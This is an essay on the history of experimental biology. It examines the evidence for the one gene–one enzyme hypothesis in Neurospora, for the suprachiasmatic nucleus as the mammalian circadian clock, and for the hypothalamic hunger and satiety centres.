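2. Cross that strain with an untreated one of the opposite mating type. The mould then forms sacs, each containing eight sexual spores. Each spore has only one set of chromosomes, so a normal copy of a gene cannot hide a mutated one.
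3. Pick out single spores by hand, so that each culture is genetically uniform.
4. Grow each spore on a complete medium, rich in vitamins and amino acids.
5. Move a little of each culture to a minimal medium containing only salts, sugar and biotin. A culture that grows on the complete medium but not here has probably lost the ability to make something it needs.
6. Add nutrients to the minimal medium one at a time until the culture grows.
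7. Cross the mutant with a normal strain. If the fault lies in one gene, four of the eight spores in each sac will need the nutrient and four will not.

Beadle and Tatum did not know how rare such mutants would be. They agreed to test 5,000 spores before giving up and, to put off any disappointment, prepared more than a thousand cultures before testing any. The 299th spore produced a mutant that needed vitamin B6 (pyridoxine), and the 1,085th produced one that needed vitamin B1 (thiamine), a rate of about one mutant in every 540 spores. Another mutant needed *p*-aminobenzoic acid. The 1941 report described these three mutants but gave breeding results only for the pyridoxine mutant. The other two later proved to have single-gene faults too.

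The experiment had good controls. Each mutant grew on the complete medium, so it was viable, and other vitamins did not help it, which showed that its need was specific. Crossing each mutant with a normal strain linked the need to a single gene.

But supplying a vitamin does not rescue the mutant by restoring the missing part, because the mutant still cannot make the vitamin. The result shows what the mould can no longer produce, but not that an enzyme is missing. Beadle and Tatum were appropriately cautious in 1941, when they thought that genes might act as enzymes themselves or determine what enzymes do, and that the relation between genes and reactions might range from one-to-one to very complex.

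### Seven genes for arginine

Making a nutrient usually takes several reactions, and mutants that need the same nutrient can be blocked at different ones. In 1944 Adrian Srb and Norman Horowitz, two members of Beadle's group, used this to work out the order of steps by which the mould makes the amino acid arginine. They gave mutants that needed arginine either arginine itself or one of two related compounds, ornithine and citrulline. Davis (2007), in *Beadle's progeny*, describes the pattern:

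| Mutants | With ornithine | With citrulline | With arginine | What the mutant cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *arg-4*, *arg-5*, *arg-6* | Grow | Grow | Grow | Make ornithine |
| *arg-2*, *arg-3* | Do not grow | Grow | Grow | Turn ornithine into citrulline |
| Others | Do not grow | Do not grow | Grow | Turn citrulline into arginine |

A mutant can grow on any compound that comes after its blocked step, but not on one that comes before it. The pathway must therefore run from ornithine to citrulline to arginine. If citrulline came before ornithine, a mutant that grew on citrulline would have to turn it into ornithine first, so it would also grow on ornithine. But *arg-2* and *arg-3* grow on citrulline and not on ornithine. This reasoning assumes that the mould can absorb each compound and that the pathway has no branches between them.

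*Biochemical Genetics of Neurospora*, a 1945 review by Tatum and Beadle, used these results to test the idea that each gene affects one enzyme. If it does, two genes that affect the same synthesis should control different steps. Srb and Horowitz had found at least seven genes for arginine synthesis. Four affected unknown reactions leading to ornithine. Two affected the conversion of ornithine to citrulline, for which biochemists had suggested two steps, and one affected the conversion of citrulline to arginine, which seemed to need only one step.

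The count fitted the hypothesis well, but partly by luck. Davis's later work showed that *arg-2* and *arg-3* both contribute to one enzyme, and that converting citrulline to arginine takes two enzymes. Supplement tests can show the order of compounds in a pathway, but not how many enzymes act between them.

Tatum and Beadle also expected the compound just before a blocked step to accumulate, as homogentisic acid does in Garrod's patients. This happened in some mutants, including a strain that could make tryptophan from indole but not from anthranilic acid, and that released anthranilic acid. In most mutants the compound did not accumulate, apparently because the mould usually converts these compounds into something else as fast as it makes them.

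A few mutants seemed to contradict the hypothesis. One had a fault in a single gene but needed two amino acids, isoleucine and valine. Tatum and Beadle suggested that the two syntheses might share an enzyme or a starting material. This explanation was ad hoc but testable, and researchers later found that the mutation affected an enzyme common to both pathways. Two other strains could make neither component of vitamin B1, which Tatum and Beadle admitted was harder to explain.

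### Delbrück's objection

Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, thought that Beadle's method might make the hypothesis look true even if it was false. If one gene were responsible for two enzymes, one that makes vitamin B6 and one that helps make nucleic acids, a mutation in that gene would deprive the mould of both products. The complete medium could supply the vitamin, but nucleic acids are too large to enter the cell. The spore would die, so the experimenter would have no culture to test.

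The method could detect a gene with two functions if nutrients could replace both, because its mutants would survive on the complete medium and turn out to need two supplements. But if most genes have at least one function that no nutrient can replace, the method would find only the exceptions. Caltech reports a colleague's recollection that Delbrück worried Beadle's group had found a small set of genes with one enzyme each and missed a much larger set with many.

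Horowitz took this seriously, although according to the National Academy of Sciences (2024) he was so committed to the hypothesis that he regarded doubters as hostile. A chance finding at the drug company Merck led to a way of testing it. Researchers there had asked for a culture of mutant 299 and discovered that it could grow without vitamin B6 if the medium was less acidic than usual. When Beadle's laboratory heard of this, the group wondered whether temperature might have similar effects. They began testing cultures at 35 °C as well as the usual 25 °C, and soon found mutants that had a nutritional need only at the higher temperature.

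A temperature-sensitive mutation often makes a protein less stable or less able to fold correctly in the heat, as *Mapping temperature‐sensitive mutations at a genome scale to engineer growth switches* explains. The cell can therefore live normally at a lower temperature even if the gene is essential. This let Horowitz and Urs Leupold keep mutants that Beadle's original method would have lost. In 1951 they collected many mutants that could not grow on minimal medium in the heat, and tested whether added nutrients would help. If Delbrück was right, few should have recovered, because the heat would disable every function of the gene and nutrients usually could not replace them all.

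Davis reports that many of the mutants grew in the heat when given a single amino acid or vitamin. Their nutritional needs were also much like those of ordinary mutants. Horowitz and Leupold concluded that genes with several functions were rare at best.

Even the mutants that no nutrient could rescue did not necessarily support Delbrück. Losing a gene with only one function would have the same result if that gene helped make something too large to enter the cell. The proportion of mutants that could not be rescued is therefore an upper limit on the proportion of tested genes with the kind of hidden second function he worried about.

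But the test covered only genes that can acquire temperature-sensitive mutations, and another method suggested that it had missed a great many. *Neurospora* cells can contain nuclei from two strains, so a nucleus with a lethal mutation may survive because the other nuclei supply what it lacks. In 1953 Atwood and Mukai used such mixed cells to count lethal mutations, and found a far larger share that no nutrient could compensate for than the test had. They suggested that some genes have only irreplaceable functions and never acquire temperature-sensitive mutations.

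Horowitz, in *Irreparable mutants in Neurospora*, calculated that about 85% of the mould's genes would have to belong to this class to explain the difference. He thought it more plausible that some mutants that would normally respond to a nutrient had died under the conditions of Atwood and Mukai's 1953 experiment. The nuclei in that experiment already carried two other mutations, and the medium contained sorbose, a sugar missing from the medium Horowitz had used. He predicted that about half of the lethal mutations would prove recoverable if someone separated them from the two others and tested them on the standard medium.

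Horowitz and Leupold's experiment is a good answer to the claim that Beadle's method could never have produced evidence against the hypothesis, because most of their mutants could have failed to respond to any nutrient. It is a weaker answer to the claim that many genes have several functions. Atwood and Mukai's genes would have been irreplaceable however many functions they had, so even the dispute over them did not bear directly on Delbrück's point. To count a gene's functions, researchers had to study the enzymes themselves.

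### Enzymes and protein chains

By the late 1950s, biochemists could measure the activity of many enzymes in mutants directly. In several cases, independent mutations that reduced or abolished the activity of the same enzyme all lay in one small segment of the genetic material. Beadle considered this especially strong evidence. If many genes helped to specify the enzyme, some of the mutations should have turned up elsewhere. Davis measured enzymes in mutants that needed pyrimidines, components of DNA and RNA, and could match all but one of the known enzymes in the pyrimidine pathway to a mutant.

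The first major amendment came from work on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Haemoglobin contains two kinds of polypeptide, or chain of amino acids, each with its own gene. In 1957 Vernon Ingram showed that sickle-cell haemoglobin differs from normal haemoglobin by a single amino acid in one kind of chain. A gene therefore specifies a chain, and a complete protein may need several genes. Biologists changed the slogan to "one gene–one polypeptide".

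This was a modest change for enzymes made of a single kind of chain. It also extended the hypothesis beyond enzymes, since haemoglobin is not one, but Beadle had allowed for this too. According to Horowitz, Beadle wrote in 1945 that a single gene will "usually" set an enzyme's final specificity, and that the same was true of other unique proteins.

The *arg-2* and *arg-3* mutants fit the amended version. The two genes specify the two chains of a single enzyme, which makes carbamyl phosphate for the arginine pathway, although in 1945 they seemed to control two different enzymes. A separate enzyme combines carbamyl phosphate with ornithine to make citrulline, and Davis found plenty of that enzyme in both mutants. They could not live on ornithine because they were short of carbamyl phosphate.

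Another gene, *pyr-3*, was harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The pyrimidine pathway also starts from carbamyl phosphate and has its own enzyme for making it. Some mutations in *pyr-3* eliminate that enzyme's activity, some eliminate the activity of the next enzyme, which uses the carbamyl phosphate, and some eliminate both. In 1970 Davis's laboratory found that the two activities stayed together when it purified the protein. The gene evidently specifies a single protein chain with both activities.

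This is the kind of two-function gene that Beadle's hypothesis ruled out, but Horowitz and Leupold's test would not have detected it. The mould needs pyrimidines whichever activity it loses, and it grows when it gets them. Nutritional tests miss a second function if the same nutrient can make up for the loss of either, or if a mutation disables only one of them. So they are better at finding genes that affect widely different parts of a cell's chemistry than at showing that a gene has only one function.

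An *arg-2* mutant needs arginine, but adding a *pyr-3* mutation, which blocks the pyrimidine pathway's use of carbamyl phosphate, removed that need. Davis proposed that the unused carbamyl phosphate accumulated and leaked into the arginine pathway. Normal cells keep the two supplies apart, so each enzyme usually serves only its own pathway. The double mutant had a substitute for what it had lost, as did the yeast that van Leeuwen and colleagues kept alive without essential genes.

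### Several proteins from one gene, or none

The amended slogan still implied that each gene produces one chain. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA. In plants, animals and fungi, the cell often then cuts pieces out of that copy and joins the rest. In alternative splicing, it joins different selections of pieces on different occasions. Cells can also edit individual letters of the RNA. *The Ever-Evolving Concept of the Gene* (Cipriano and Ballarino, 2018) explains that a single gene can therefore produce several related proteins without any change to its DNA.

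Many genes specify no protein because their functional product is RNA. Ribosomal and transfer RNAs help to build proteins, while *Xist* RNA helps to shut down one of the two X chromosomes in the cells of female mammals. Such genes refute Tatum and Beadle's suggestion that "probably all genes" act primarily through enzymes. They do not affect the narrower conclusion about genes for vitamins and amino acids, for which Tatum and Beadle had evidence.

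The number of RNA genes is less clear. Cipriano and Ballarino report that cells copy at least 60% of the human genome into RNA, although only a minority of the copied genes code for proteins. They take the scale of this copying, and evidence that cells control it during development, as a sign that much of the RNA is functional. But a cell may copy DNA without using the resulting RNA, and researchers know what only a limited number of the longer RNAs do. Experiments in which removing a particular RNA causes a fault are much better evidence of function, and Cipriano and Ballarino cite several in mice.

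These discoveries have also made the gene itself harder to define. Genes can overlap or lie inside one another, and the cell can start copying the same gene at different places. Davis says that even the working definition of a gene has disappeared. For a typical mutant of the kind Beadle studied, though, biologists still attribute the loss of an enzyme to a change in a particular stretch of DNA. The mould needs the vitamin because the altered DNA no longer specifies a working enzyme, which is the original explanation with more detail. The claim therefore still holds for the site and its function, but genes and enzymes do not match one to one in either direction.

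### The method and the hypothesis

Several people close to the work have valued Beadle and Tatum's method more than the hypothesis. Lederberg, who shared the 1958 Nobel Prize with them, calls the use of mutations to analyse biochemical pathways their more enduring legacy. By 1990 the catalogue of *Neurospora* genes had more than 500 entries, and biologists used the approach so routinely that they rarely cited the papers that introduced it. Horowitz, the hypothesis's most determined defender, considered the method Beadle's most inspired contribution to genetics. Davis thinks that by 1958, and perhaps even by 1948, "one gene, one enzyme" was only the name of a research programme.

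This ranking makes sense because the method can work even when the hypothesis is not exactly right. Supplements correctly placed *arg-2* and *arg-3* between ornithine and citrulline, even though the two genes share an enzyme. The method also worked in other organisms. Tatum used it to produce mutant bacteria, and Lederberg used those mutants to show that bacteria can exchange and recombine genes.

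But Horowitz (1995), in *One-gene-one-enzyme*, defends the importance of the idea behind the slogan. He agrees with a textbook that biology's most important discovery was probably that genes carry instructions for proteins. That broader idea has lasted much better than the exact one-to-one relation.

Beadle insisted that the hypothesis came first and led to the *Neurospora* experiments. He and Tatum were so confident in it that they never doubted the mutants existed and worried only that they might lose heart before finding one. Beadle still welcomed exceptions. When Davis used mutants that Beadle's group had collected and found that *pyr-3* seemed to have two functions, Beadle smiled and encouraged him to publish.

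## The brain's daily clock in the suprachiasmatic nucleus

A circadian rhythm is a cycle of roughly 24 hours that an organism generates internally, such as the daily alternation of activity and rest. If an animal lives in constant darkness with no other clue to the time, its rhythm free-runs, continuing at its own period, which is usually a little longer or shorter than 24 hours. Bechtel (2024) recounts in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy of Mammalian Circadian Timekeepers?* that the rhythms' persistence and distinct periods had convinced most researchers by 1960 that they come from inside the body. A response to the surroundings would stop when the cues stopped and would not have its own period. Normally, daylight corrects the rhythm every day.

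The suprachiasmatic nucleus (SCN) is a pair of small clusters of nerve cells in the hypothalamus. The clusters lie on either side of the third ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, just above the optic chiasm, where the nerves from the two eyes meet. In 1972 two pairs of researchers produced evidence that the SCN contains the daily clock in mammals.

### The lesions of 1972

Robert Moore reasoned that if light resets the clock, a nerve pathway must run to it from the eye, and in rodents he traced one from the retina to the SCN. When he and Victor Eichler then destroyed the SCN in rats, the daily rise and fall of corticosterone, an adrenal hormone, disappeared. In the same year, Friedrich Stephan and Irving Zucker reported that rats with similar lesions lost their daily rhythms of drinking and wheel-running.

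Honma (2022), in *視交叉上核研究今昔*, a memoir of research on the nucleus, remarks on how slight these famous papers are. Stephan and Zucker compared how much lesioned rats moved in the light and in the dark, and showed records from two animals. They did not analyze periods or include photographs of the damage. Moore and Eichler's paper was also short but had better controls. Blinded rats kept a free-running rhythm. Cutting either of two visual pathways further along left the rats in step with the light, so the signal that resets the clock must branch off soon after the optic nerves enter the brain. A knife cut behind the SCN abolished the corticosterone rhythm, while a cut in front of it did not.

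The cut behind the nucleus also shows a weakness in the argument from lesions. It ended the rhythm while leaving the nucleus in place, presumably because it severed fibres that carry the timing signal towards the glands but do not generate it. Destroying the SCN could also have ended the rhythm if the clock were somewhere else and the nucleus only passed its signal on. As Honma points out, neither paper could exclude this possibility.

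### An island of tissue

If the SCN only relays a rhythm, it should lose that rhythm when cut off from the rest of the brain. Inouye and Kawamura tested this in rats in 1979. They cut around a block of hypothalamus containing the SCN with a Halász knife, a fine bent blade that is lowered to the base of the brain and rotated. They also removed the rats' eyes. Electrodes recorded nerve activity inside the block and at one of many sites outside it. All these sites have a clear daily rhythm in an intact rat. After the cut, the rhythm vanished at every recorded site outside the block but continued inside it.

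Honma credits this experiment with first proving that the SCN is itself the clock. A 2024 review that Honma wrote with Ono, Weaver and others, *The suprachiasmatic nucleus at 50*, is more cautious. It notes that Inouye and Kawamura also concluded that the rats' behaviour had lost its rhythm, but from few animals. *Circadian locomotor rhythms, but not photoperiodic responses, survive surgical isolation* (1991) notes that such a loss need not come from cutting the fibres, since the knife can also kill cells in the island or cause scarring. In that study, hamsters with an isolated SCN still had daily rhythms of activity but no longer responded to changes in day length.

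The island experiment shows that the SCN, or something close beside it, can sustain a rhythm without nerve signals from elsewhere. Later recordings provided much stronger evidence. In slices of the nucleus kept in a dish, neurons fired about eight or nine times a second during the daytime hours and three or four times a second at night. Even single cells separated from their neighbours remained rhythmic for weeks, with periods from 21.25 to 26.25 hours. But a tissue can keep time without controlling when an animal runs or sleeps.

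### Hamsters with a 20-hour day

In the 1980s several groups restored daily rhythms to rodents without an SCN by grafting fetal hypothalamus into their brains. This was better evidence but still ambiguous, because the graft might have replaced a missing relay, or released something that let a surviving clock in the host take effect again.

In 1990, Martin Ralph, Russell Foster, Fred Davis and Michael Menaker transplanted tissue from the suprachiasmatic nucleus (SCN) between hamsters, some of which had a mutation called *tau*. In constant darkness, a normal hamster's activity has a period of about 24 hours. One copy of the mutation shortens the period to about 22 hours, and two copies shorten it to about 20. The researchers destroyed the host's SCN, which abolished its rhythm, and implanted a small graft from the SCN region of a young donor with a different version of the gene.

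| Host | Host's period before surgery | Donor | Donor's period | Host's period after the graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | About 24 h | Mutant | About 20 or 22 h | The donor's |
| Mutant | About 20 or 22 h | Normal | About 24 h | The donor's |

Only the grafted cells carried the donor's version of the gene, so a normal hamster that began living a 20-hour day must have been getting its timing from them. If the graft had merely reconnected or revived a clock elsewhere in the host's body, the animal should have returned to its old period. Doing the experiment in both directions also ruled out some other explanations, such as that brain surgery shortens the period or that the faster of two clocks always sets it. A patient's recovery on sheep thyroid gives no comparable evidence of where the hormone came from, because one working thyroid has much the same effect as another.

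*The Mammalian Circadian Timing System and the Suprachiasmatic Nucleus as Its Pacemaker* calls this definitive proof that the SCN is the clock for behaviour. That seems right, though the grafts contained some surrounding tissue. Other findings narrow down the site. *Control of Circadian Behavior by Transplanted Suprachiasmatic Nuclei* (Menaker, 1994) reports that grafts tended to work when they contained patches of cells making vasoactive intestinal peptide, a signalling molecule typical of part of the SCN, and to fail when they did not. In other experiments, SCN grafts restored rhythms in the livers of lesioned hamsters, but grafts of cerebral cortex did not.

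Menaker's plan for the project predicted that the donor's genes alone would determine the restored period. This was probably a fairly safe prediction by then, since the paper appeared less than four months after the project began. The plan also made a riskier prediction, that the graft would bring its phase with it, so that a recipient would start running at the hour set by the donor's previous cycle of light and dark. Instead, the recipients' phases had no relation to the donor mother's light cycle or to the time of the operation, although recipients of grafts from the same litter tended to agree with one another. Menaker suggested that the fetal clock is easily disturbed and that some part of the procedure had shifted it. The agreement within litters gives this explanation some support, but he proposed it after seeing the results.

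In another experiment, Menaker and Michael Vogelbaum destroyed only part of the SCN in normal hamsters and added a graft from a 20-hour mutant. The animals' activity then showed both the host's period and the graft's. Two sets of SCN cells can therefore influence the same behaviour at the same time.

The test depends on each genotype having a reasonably stable period, and the mutants' periods were not perfectly stable. One male with two copies of *tau* was kept in darkness for about five months, and its period lengthened from 20 hours to 23.8 and then 27.6 before dropping back to 20.4. Menaker attributed the change to the shrinking and regrowth of the animal's testes, which happens to hamsters in prolonged darkness. Such drift could confuse the result from a single animal, but it could hardly make recipients match their donors in both directions.

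### Grafts in capsules

An SCN graft can restore daily rhythms without growing new nerve connections, although the earlier transplants had not shown this and most researchers assumed the connections were necessary. In 1996 Rae Silver and colleagues sealed SCN tissue in polymer capsules that let molecules diffuse out but kept nerve fibres in, and implanted them in hamsters without an SCN. The hamsters regained their daily rhythms of activity, so something that diffuses out of the nucleus is enough to time activity, much as Berthold's unconnected testes were enough to give a capon its comb. This also helps to explain why the hamsters in the 1991 experiment kept their daily schedule after their SCN had been isolated with a knife.

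Even grafts without a capsule restore the daily rhythm of activity but not that of hormone secretion, according to *Mutual Shaping of Circadian Body-Wide Synchronization by the Suprachiasmatic Nucleus*. Secretion may need nerve fibres that a graft fails to regrow. Alternatively, the signal may travel through tiny blood vessels that anatomists have since found between the SCN and a neighbouring part of the brain, similar to those that link the hypothalamus to the pituitary. Either way, the evidence from donors' periods applies only to the activity rhythm that Stephan and Zucker measured, not to the hormone rhythm that Moore and Eichler measured.

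### Clocks in most tissues

For 25 years nearly everyone assumed that the SCN was the only clock in a mammal's body, apart from one in the retina. In 1998 a group in Geneva briefly treated rat fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) with concentrated serum. The cells had been in culture, away from any brain, for 25 years. The serum set off daily cycles in the activity of several genes, including some from the clock mechanism in SCN cells. The cycles faded over about three days, which suggested that other tissues can keep time only while the SCN keeps driving them.

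That conclusion was wrong because the researchers had measured whole populations of cells. When others filmed single fibroblasts in 2004, using genes that make a cell glow, each cell kept cycling, but the cells drifted out of sync. Suppose two cells start together, one with a period of 22 hours and the other with a period of 26. After 72 hours the faster cell has completed 3.27 cycles and the slower one 2.77, so they are half a cycle apart, and one peaks when the other is at its lowest. In a dish of thousands of cells with different periods, the average goes flat even though every cell is still cycling.

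A lost rhythm can therefore mean that many clocks are still running but out of sync, as well as that a clock was destroyed or its connection severed. This seems to be part of what happens in animals without an SCN. In such mice, the liver's clock can keep running, but more weakly and out of step with other organs, as *The metabolic significance of peripheral tissue clocks* (2025) describes.

The discovery that other tissues keep time also weakened much of the older evidence. Ono and colleagues concede that most of the classic studies had shown only that the SCN can keep a rhythm by itself, a property now known to be common. Isolated liver tissue, for example, can do the same. The transplants that gave recipients the donor's period are still strong evidence, because they showed that the SCN sets the timing of an animal's behaviour.

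One of these other clocks, in the liver, apparently times the release of sugar for the hours between meals. When researchers disabled a core clock gene only in the livers of mice, the animals' blood sugar fell too low during the hours when they normally fast.

### Rhythms set by meals

Researchers had evidence of a second clock long before 1998. *Suprachiasmatic nuclear lesions do not abolish food-shifted circadian adrenal and temperature rhythmicity* (1977) describes nocturnal animals that could eat and drink only in the daytime. Their body temperature and adrenal hormone rhythms shifted to match, and the shifted rhythms persisted even in animals whose SCN lesions had made them arrhythmic under normal conditions. Moore and Eichler's evidence pointing to the SCN, five years earlier, had been the loss of the adrenal rhythm after SCN lesions, but regular mealtimes could produce an adrenal rhythm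 in animals with such lesions.

Fixed mealtimes also affect behaviour. Rodents fed at the same time each day become active one to three hours beforehand. *Beyond the light-driven pacemaker* (2026) notes that this anticipation survives the destruction of the SCN and also occurs in mice lacking all three *Period* genes, which are part of the standard clock mechanism. In *Middle-aged mice show delayed and destabilized food-anticipatory circadian activity under restricted feeding* (2026), young adult mice remained active at the old mealtime for several days in constant darkness after food became freely available. The extra activity then gradually merged with their ordinary rhythm. This supports the idea that the anticipation depends on a clock rather than on hunger building up since the last meal. The experiment doesn't show where the clock is, because these mice had an intact SCN.

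Nobody has found the site of the separate clock that lets animals anticipate regular mealtimes. Researchers have proposed another part of the hypothalamus, the cerebellum and various organs outside the brain, but none has proved both necessary and sufficient. The mechanism may well be spread over several of them.

A daily rhythm can survive lesions of the suprachiasmatic nucleus even without scheduled meals. Satinoff and Prosser (1988), in *Suprachiasmatic Nuclear Lesions Eliminate Circadian Rhythms of Drinking and Activity*, found that rats whose lesions had eliminated their drinking and activity rhythms still had a daily rhythm of body temperature, although its strength, timing and period had changed.

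### Ringmaster, conductor or colleague

As evidence accumulated, researchers changed their metaphor for the SCN. Bechtel describes a shift from a circus ringmaster, without whom the animals do nothing, to an orchestra conductor, without whom the musicians can still play but drift out of sync. Even the conductor metaphor may overstate the SCN's control. When experimenters moved rodents' meals to the daytime, the liver's clock shifted by about 10 hours within two days, while the SCN stayed aligned with the light cycle.

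Bechtel would drop the idea of a top-level clock and treat the SCN as one specialist in a network, responding mainly to light but also influenced by the other specialists. The SCN has receptors for leptin and for ghrelin, a hunger hormone from the stomach, and leptin shifts the rhythm of SCN slices in a dish. Daytime feeding also reduces the SCN's electrical activity. Bechtel admits it is still unclear what the SCN does with such information in a living animal.

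Recent reviews have only partly revised the view of the SCN as the body's central clock. *The metabolic significance of peripheral tissue clocks* still gives it the predominant role in driving daily behaviour and synchronising other tissues. *From Cellular Stress to Systemic Adaptation* (2026) calls the system hierarchical, with the SCN as its central pacemaker, but notes that nearly every tissue has its own clock and also responds to food, exercise and hormones. *Beyond the light-driven pacemaker* describes the SCN as a coordinator of several kinds of cue. It reports that nerve cells excited by feeding connect to the part of the SCN that receives light signals, and that this connection can affect how strongly an animal anticipates its meals.

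These accounts disagree mostly about how much control the suprachiasmatic nucleus has over the body's other clocks. All of them still place the clock identified in 1972 there and have it timing daily activity, but none treats it as the only clock. The older view, in which it governs the others, holds up rather well for wheel-running in constant darkness. Ralph's hamsters took on the donor's period after the transplant, whereas they should have settled somewhere between their own period and the donor's if their other clocks had much influence. The older view holds up less well for the liver, whose clock can follow mealtimes when an animal eats at unusual hours.

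## The eating centres of the hypothalamus

The hypothalamus contains two regions that physiologists in the 1950s identified as the brain's centres for hunger and satiety. Rats with damage to the first starved with food in front of them, and rats with damage to the second ate until they were obese. Electrical stimulation seemed to confirm both claims, but by the mid-1970s researchers had found other explanations for much of this evidence.

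### Obese rats and starving rats

*Central Nervous Mechanisms Related to Feeding and Appetite* (Rolls, 1981) recounts that physicians in the early twentieth century knew that damage at the base of the brain can make people overeat and become obese. The pituitary hangs just below the hypothalamus, so damage to either might have been responsible. *Experimental Hypothalamico-Hypophyseal Obesity in the Rat* (Hetherington and Ranson, 1939) describes injecting chromic acid into the pituitaries of more than 50 rats. Only three became obese, and all three also had extensive damage to the hypothalamus. The researchers then used electric current to destroy parts of the hypothalamus in 12 other rats. Nearly all quickly became obese, and some reached almost twice the weight of their littermates.

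*Hypothalamic lesions and adiposity in the rat* (Hetherington and Ranson, 1940) reports further lesions in young and adult rats, made using a frame that holds the skull and positions the electrode by coordinates. Physiologists came to attribute the resulting obesity to damage in and around the ventromedial nucleus, a cluster of cells near the midline. According to Kissileff, in *John Brobeck, and the Hypothalamic Control of Eating (I)*, Brobeck's group at Yale showed in 1943 that rats with such lesions became obese mainly because they overate.

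The second centre was discovered by accident. Moran (2014), in *Bal Anand and John Brobeck and the Hypothalamic Control of Eating (II)*, recounts that Brobeck asked Anand, a young Indian physician, to repeat the ventromedial lesions. Anand's rats stopped eating and died. A faulty instrument had passed too much current, which spread the lesions outwards into the lateral hypothalamus.

Anand and Brobeck (1951), in *Hypothalamic Control of Food Intake in Rats and Cats*, then made lesions of different sizes and positions in 94 rats. Small lesions on both sides, 2 mm from the midline and level with the ventromedial nucleus, ended eating completely. A lesion on one side had no effect until they made a matching one on the other. They also tested the surrounding tissue:

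| Position of the two small lesions | Rats | Eating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| At the critical point | 5 | None; all died within 12 days |
| 0.5 mm further out | 3 | Resumed after one to five days |
| 0.5 mm nearer the midline | 4 | Reduced or absent for up to a week, then slightly above normal |
| 1 mm in front | 3 | Resumed after one or two days |
| 1 mm behind | 3 | Reduced or absent for up to four days, then normal |
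| 0.5 to 1 mm above | 2 | Resumed after two days |

Anand and Brobeck carefully tested lesions at neighbouring sites as controls, although one rat with lesions 1 mm below the lateral point also ate almost nothing and died. In nine rats already obese from medial lesions, lateral lesions stopped the overeating at once. Medial lesions did not make rats starving from lateral lesions eat again. Anand and Brobeck called the lateral area a "feeding center" and concluded that the medial region normally restrains it.

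The short report *Localization of a "Feeding Center" in the Hypothalamus of the Rat* acknowledged that the lesions had cut some of the large bundles of nerve fibres that run through the lateral area. It argued that damage to local cells was the more likely reason the rats stopped eating, because lesions nearby would have cut the same fibres without stopping the rats from eating. This is a good argument about a bundle that runs straight from front to back, but it does not rule out one that crosses the area only at that level or changes position as it passes.

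### Stellar's two centres

In 1953 Anand and José Delgado reported that electrically stimulating the lateral hypothalamus made animals eat more. Stimulating the ventromedial region could stop them eating. In *The physiology of motivation*, Stellar (1954) built such results into a general theory that the amount of motivated behaviour depends on the amount of activity in certain excitatory centres of the hypothalamus. In this theory, the lateral area was the excitatory centre for eating, and the ventromedial nucleus was a satiety centre that opposed it. In *The lateral hypothalamus and motivated behavior*, Winn (1995) wrote that Stellar's model had dominated thinking about the neurobiology of motivation for 40 years.

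Later experiments made the eating evoked by stimulation look even more like hunger. Coons, Levak and Miller (1965) found in *Lateral Hypothalamus* that stimulated rats learned to press a bar for food and pressed only a bar that delivered it. In the 1970s surgeons stimulated the lateral hypothalamus of five obese patients. Three reported strong hunger, and one felt able to "eat a whole fried chicken with chips".

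### Fibres passing through

In 1961 Peter Morgane showed that the lesions that most effectively stopped rats from eating lay far to the side and damaged fibres from the globus pallidus, a neighbouring structure involved in movement. Damaging those fibres outside the hypothalamus could also stop rats from eating. Anand and Brobeck could have run this kind of test with the techniques they had, by following the main fibre bundles out of the lateral area and cutting them elsewhere.

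A more selective test became possible after anatomists had mapped the brain's dopamine fibres and pharmacologists had found a poison, 6-hydroxydopamine, that destroys them while sparing most others. In *Adipsia and aphagia after 6-hydroxydopamine induced degeneration of the nigro-striatal dopamine system*, Ungerstedt (1971) used it on a pathway that runs from the midbrain to the striatum and passes close to the lateral hypothalamus. Rats that lost this pathway on both sides stopped eating and drinking, moved little, had trouble starting any activity and no longer explored.

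In 1974 John Marshall and colleagues found that lateral hypothalamic lesions damaged the same pathway, and that the injured rats could not turn properly towards things they saw or felt, including food. A rat in that condition may starve even if its hunger is intact. This probably doesn't fully explain why Anand and Brobeck's rats stopped eating, since they moved about normally for the first few days and sometimes pushed the food cup away. But Anand and Brobeck's daily records covered only food and body weight. They could easily have measured water intake and checked whether the rats responded to touch in 1951, and these tests could have shown that the rats had lost much more than their appetite.

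Another symptom had been wrongly attributed to the lateral hypothalamus. Rats with large lesions there gaped and shook their heads at the taste of sugar, as if it were bitter. Urstadt and Berridge (2020), in *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, explain that this reaction comes from losing cells in the ventral pallidum, a structure just in front of the lateral hypothalamus.

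By the late 1970s, researchers could kill nerve cells while leaving passing fibres intact by injecting kainic acid. Rats treated this way in the lateral hypothalamus ate and drank less, though Rolls describes only "some" loss. Local cells therefore contribute to eating, but cut fibres probably caused much of the starvation reported in 1951.

Stimulation has the same weakness as an ordinary lesion, because the current excites passing fibres as well as local cells. Putnam's control for current spread in the motor cortex did not solve this problem either.

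### One electrode, several behaviours

Stimulating the hypothalamus made some rats eat, some drink and some gnaw wood. Researchers took this as evidence that each electrode had reached a circuit for one behaviour. In *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus*, Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1968) tested this by changing what was available to the rats. If a rat always ate when stimulated, they took the food away and kept stimulating through the same electrode. In time the rat might start to drink or gnaw as reliably as it had eaten.

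The finding casts doubt on the idea of a feeding centre because a rat tested only with food cannot show that the current could make it do something else. Researchers could have tested for other behaviours as soon as they had electrodes that evoked eating. The same three researchers concluded in *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation* (1970) that the hypothalamus has much less anatomical specificity than people had assumed.

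An early hint of this came from *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), which reported that every rat that ate when stimulated would also work eagerly to switch the current on. If the current simply made rats hungry, it is hard to see why they would want more of it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* attributes such effects largely to the dopamine system, which these electrodes activated indirectly, and notes that free stimulation could also trigger sexual or parental behaviour.

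The evoked behaviour was still somewhat selective. In *Physiological control of hypothalamically elicited feeding and drinking*, Devor, Wise and colleagues studied 17 rats that both ate and drank when stimulated. Giving them food reduced the evoked eating but not the drinking, and giving them water did the reverse. The current seems to have made the rats more inclined to act on whatever was available, while ordinary hunger and thirst still affected what they chose.

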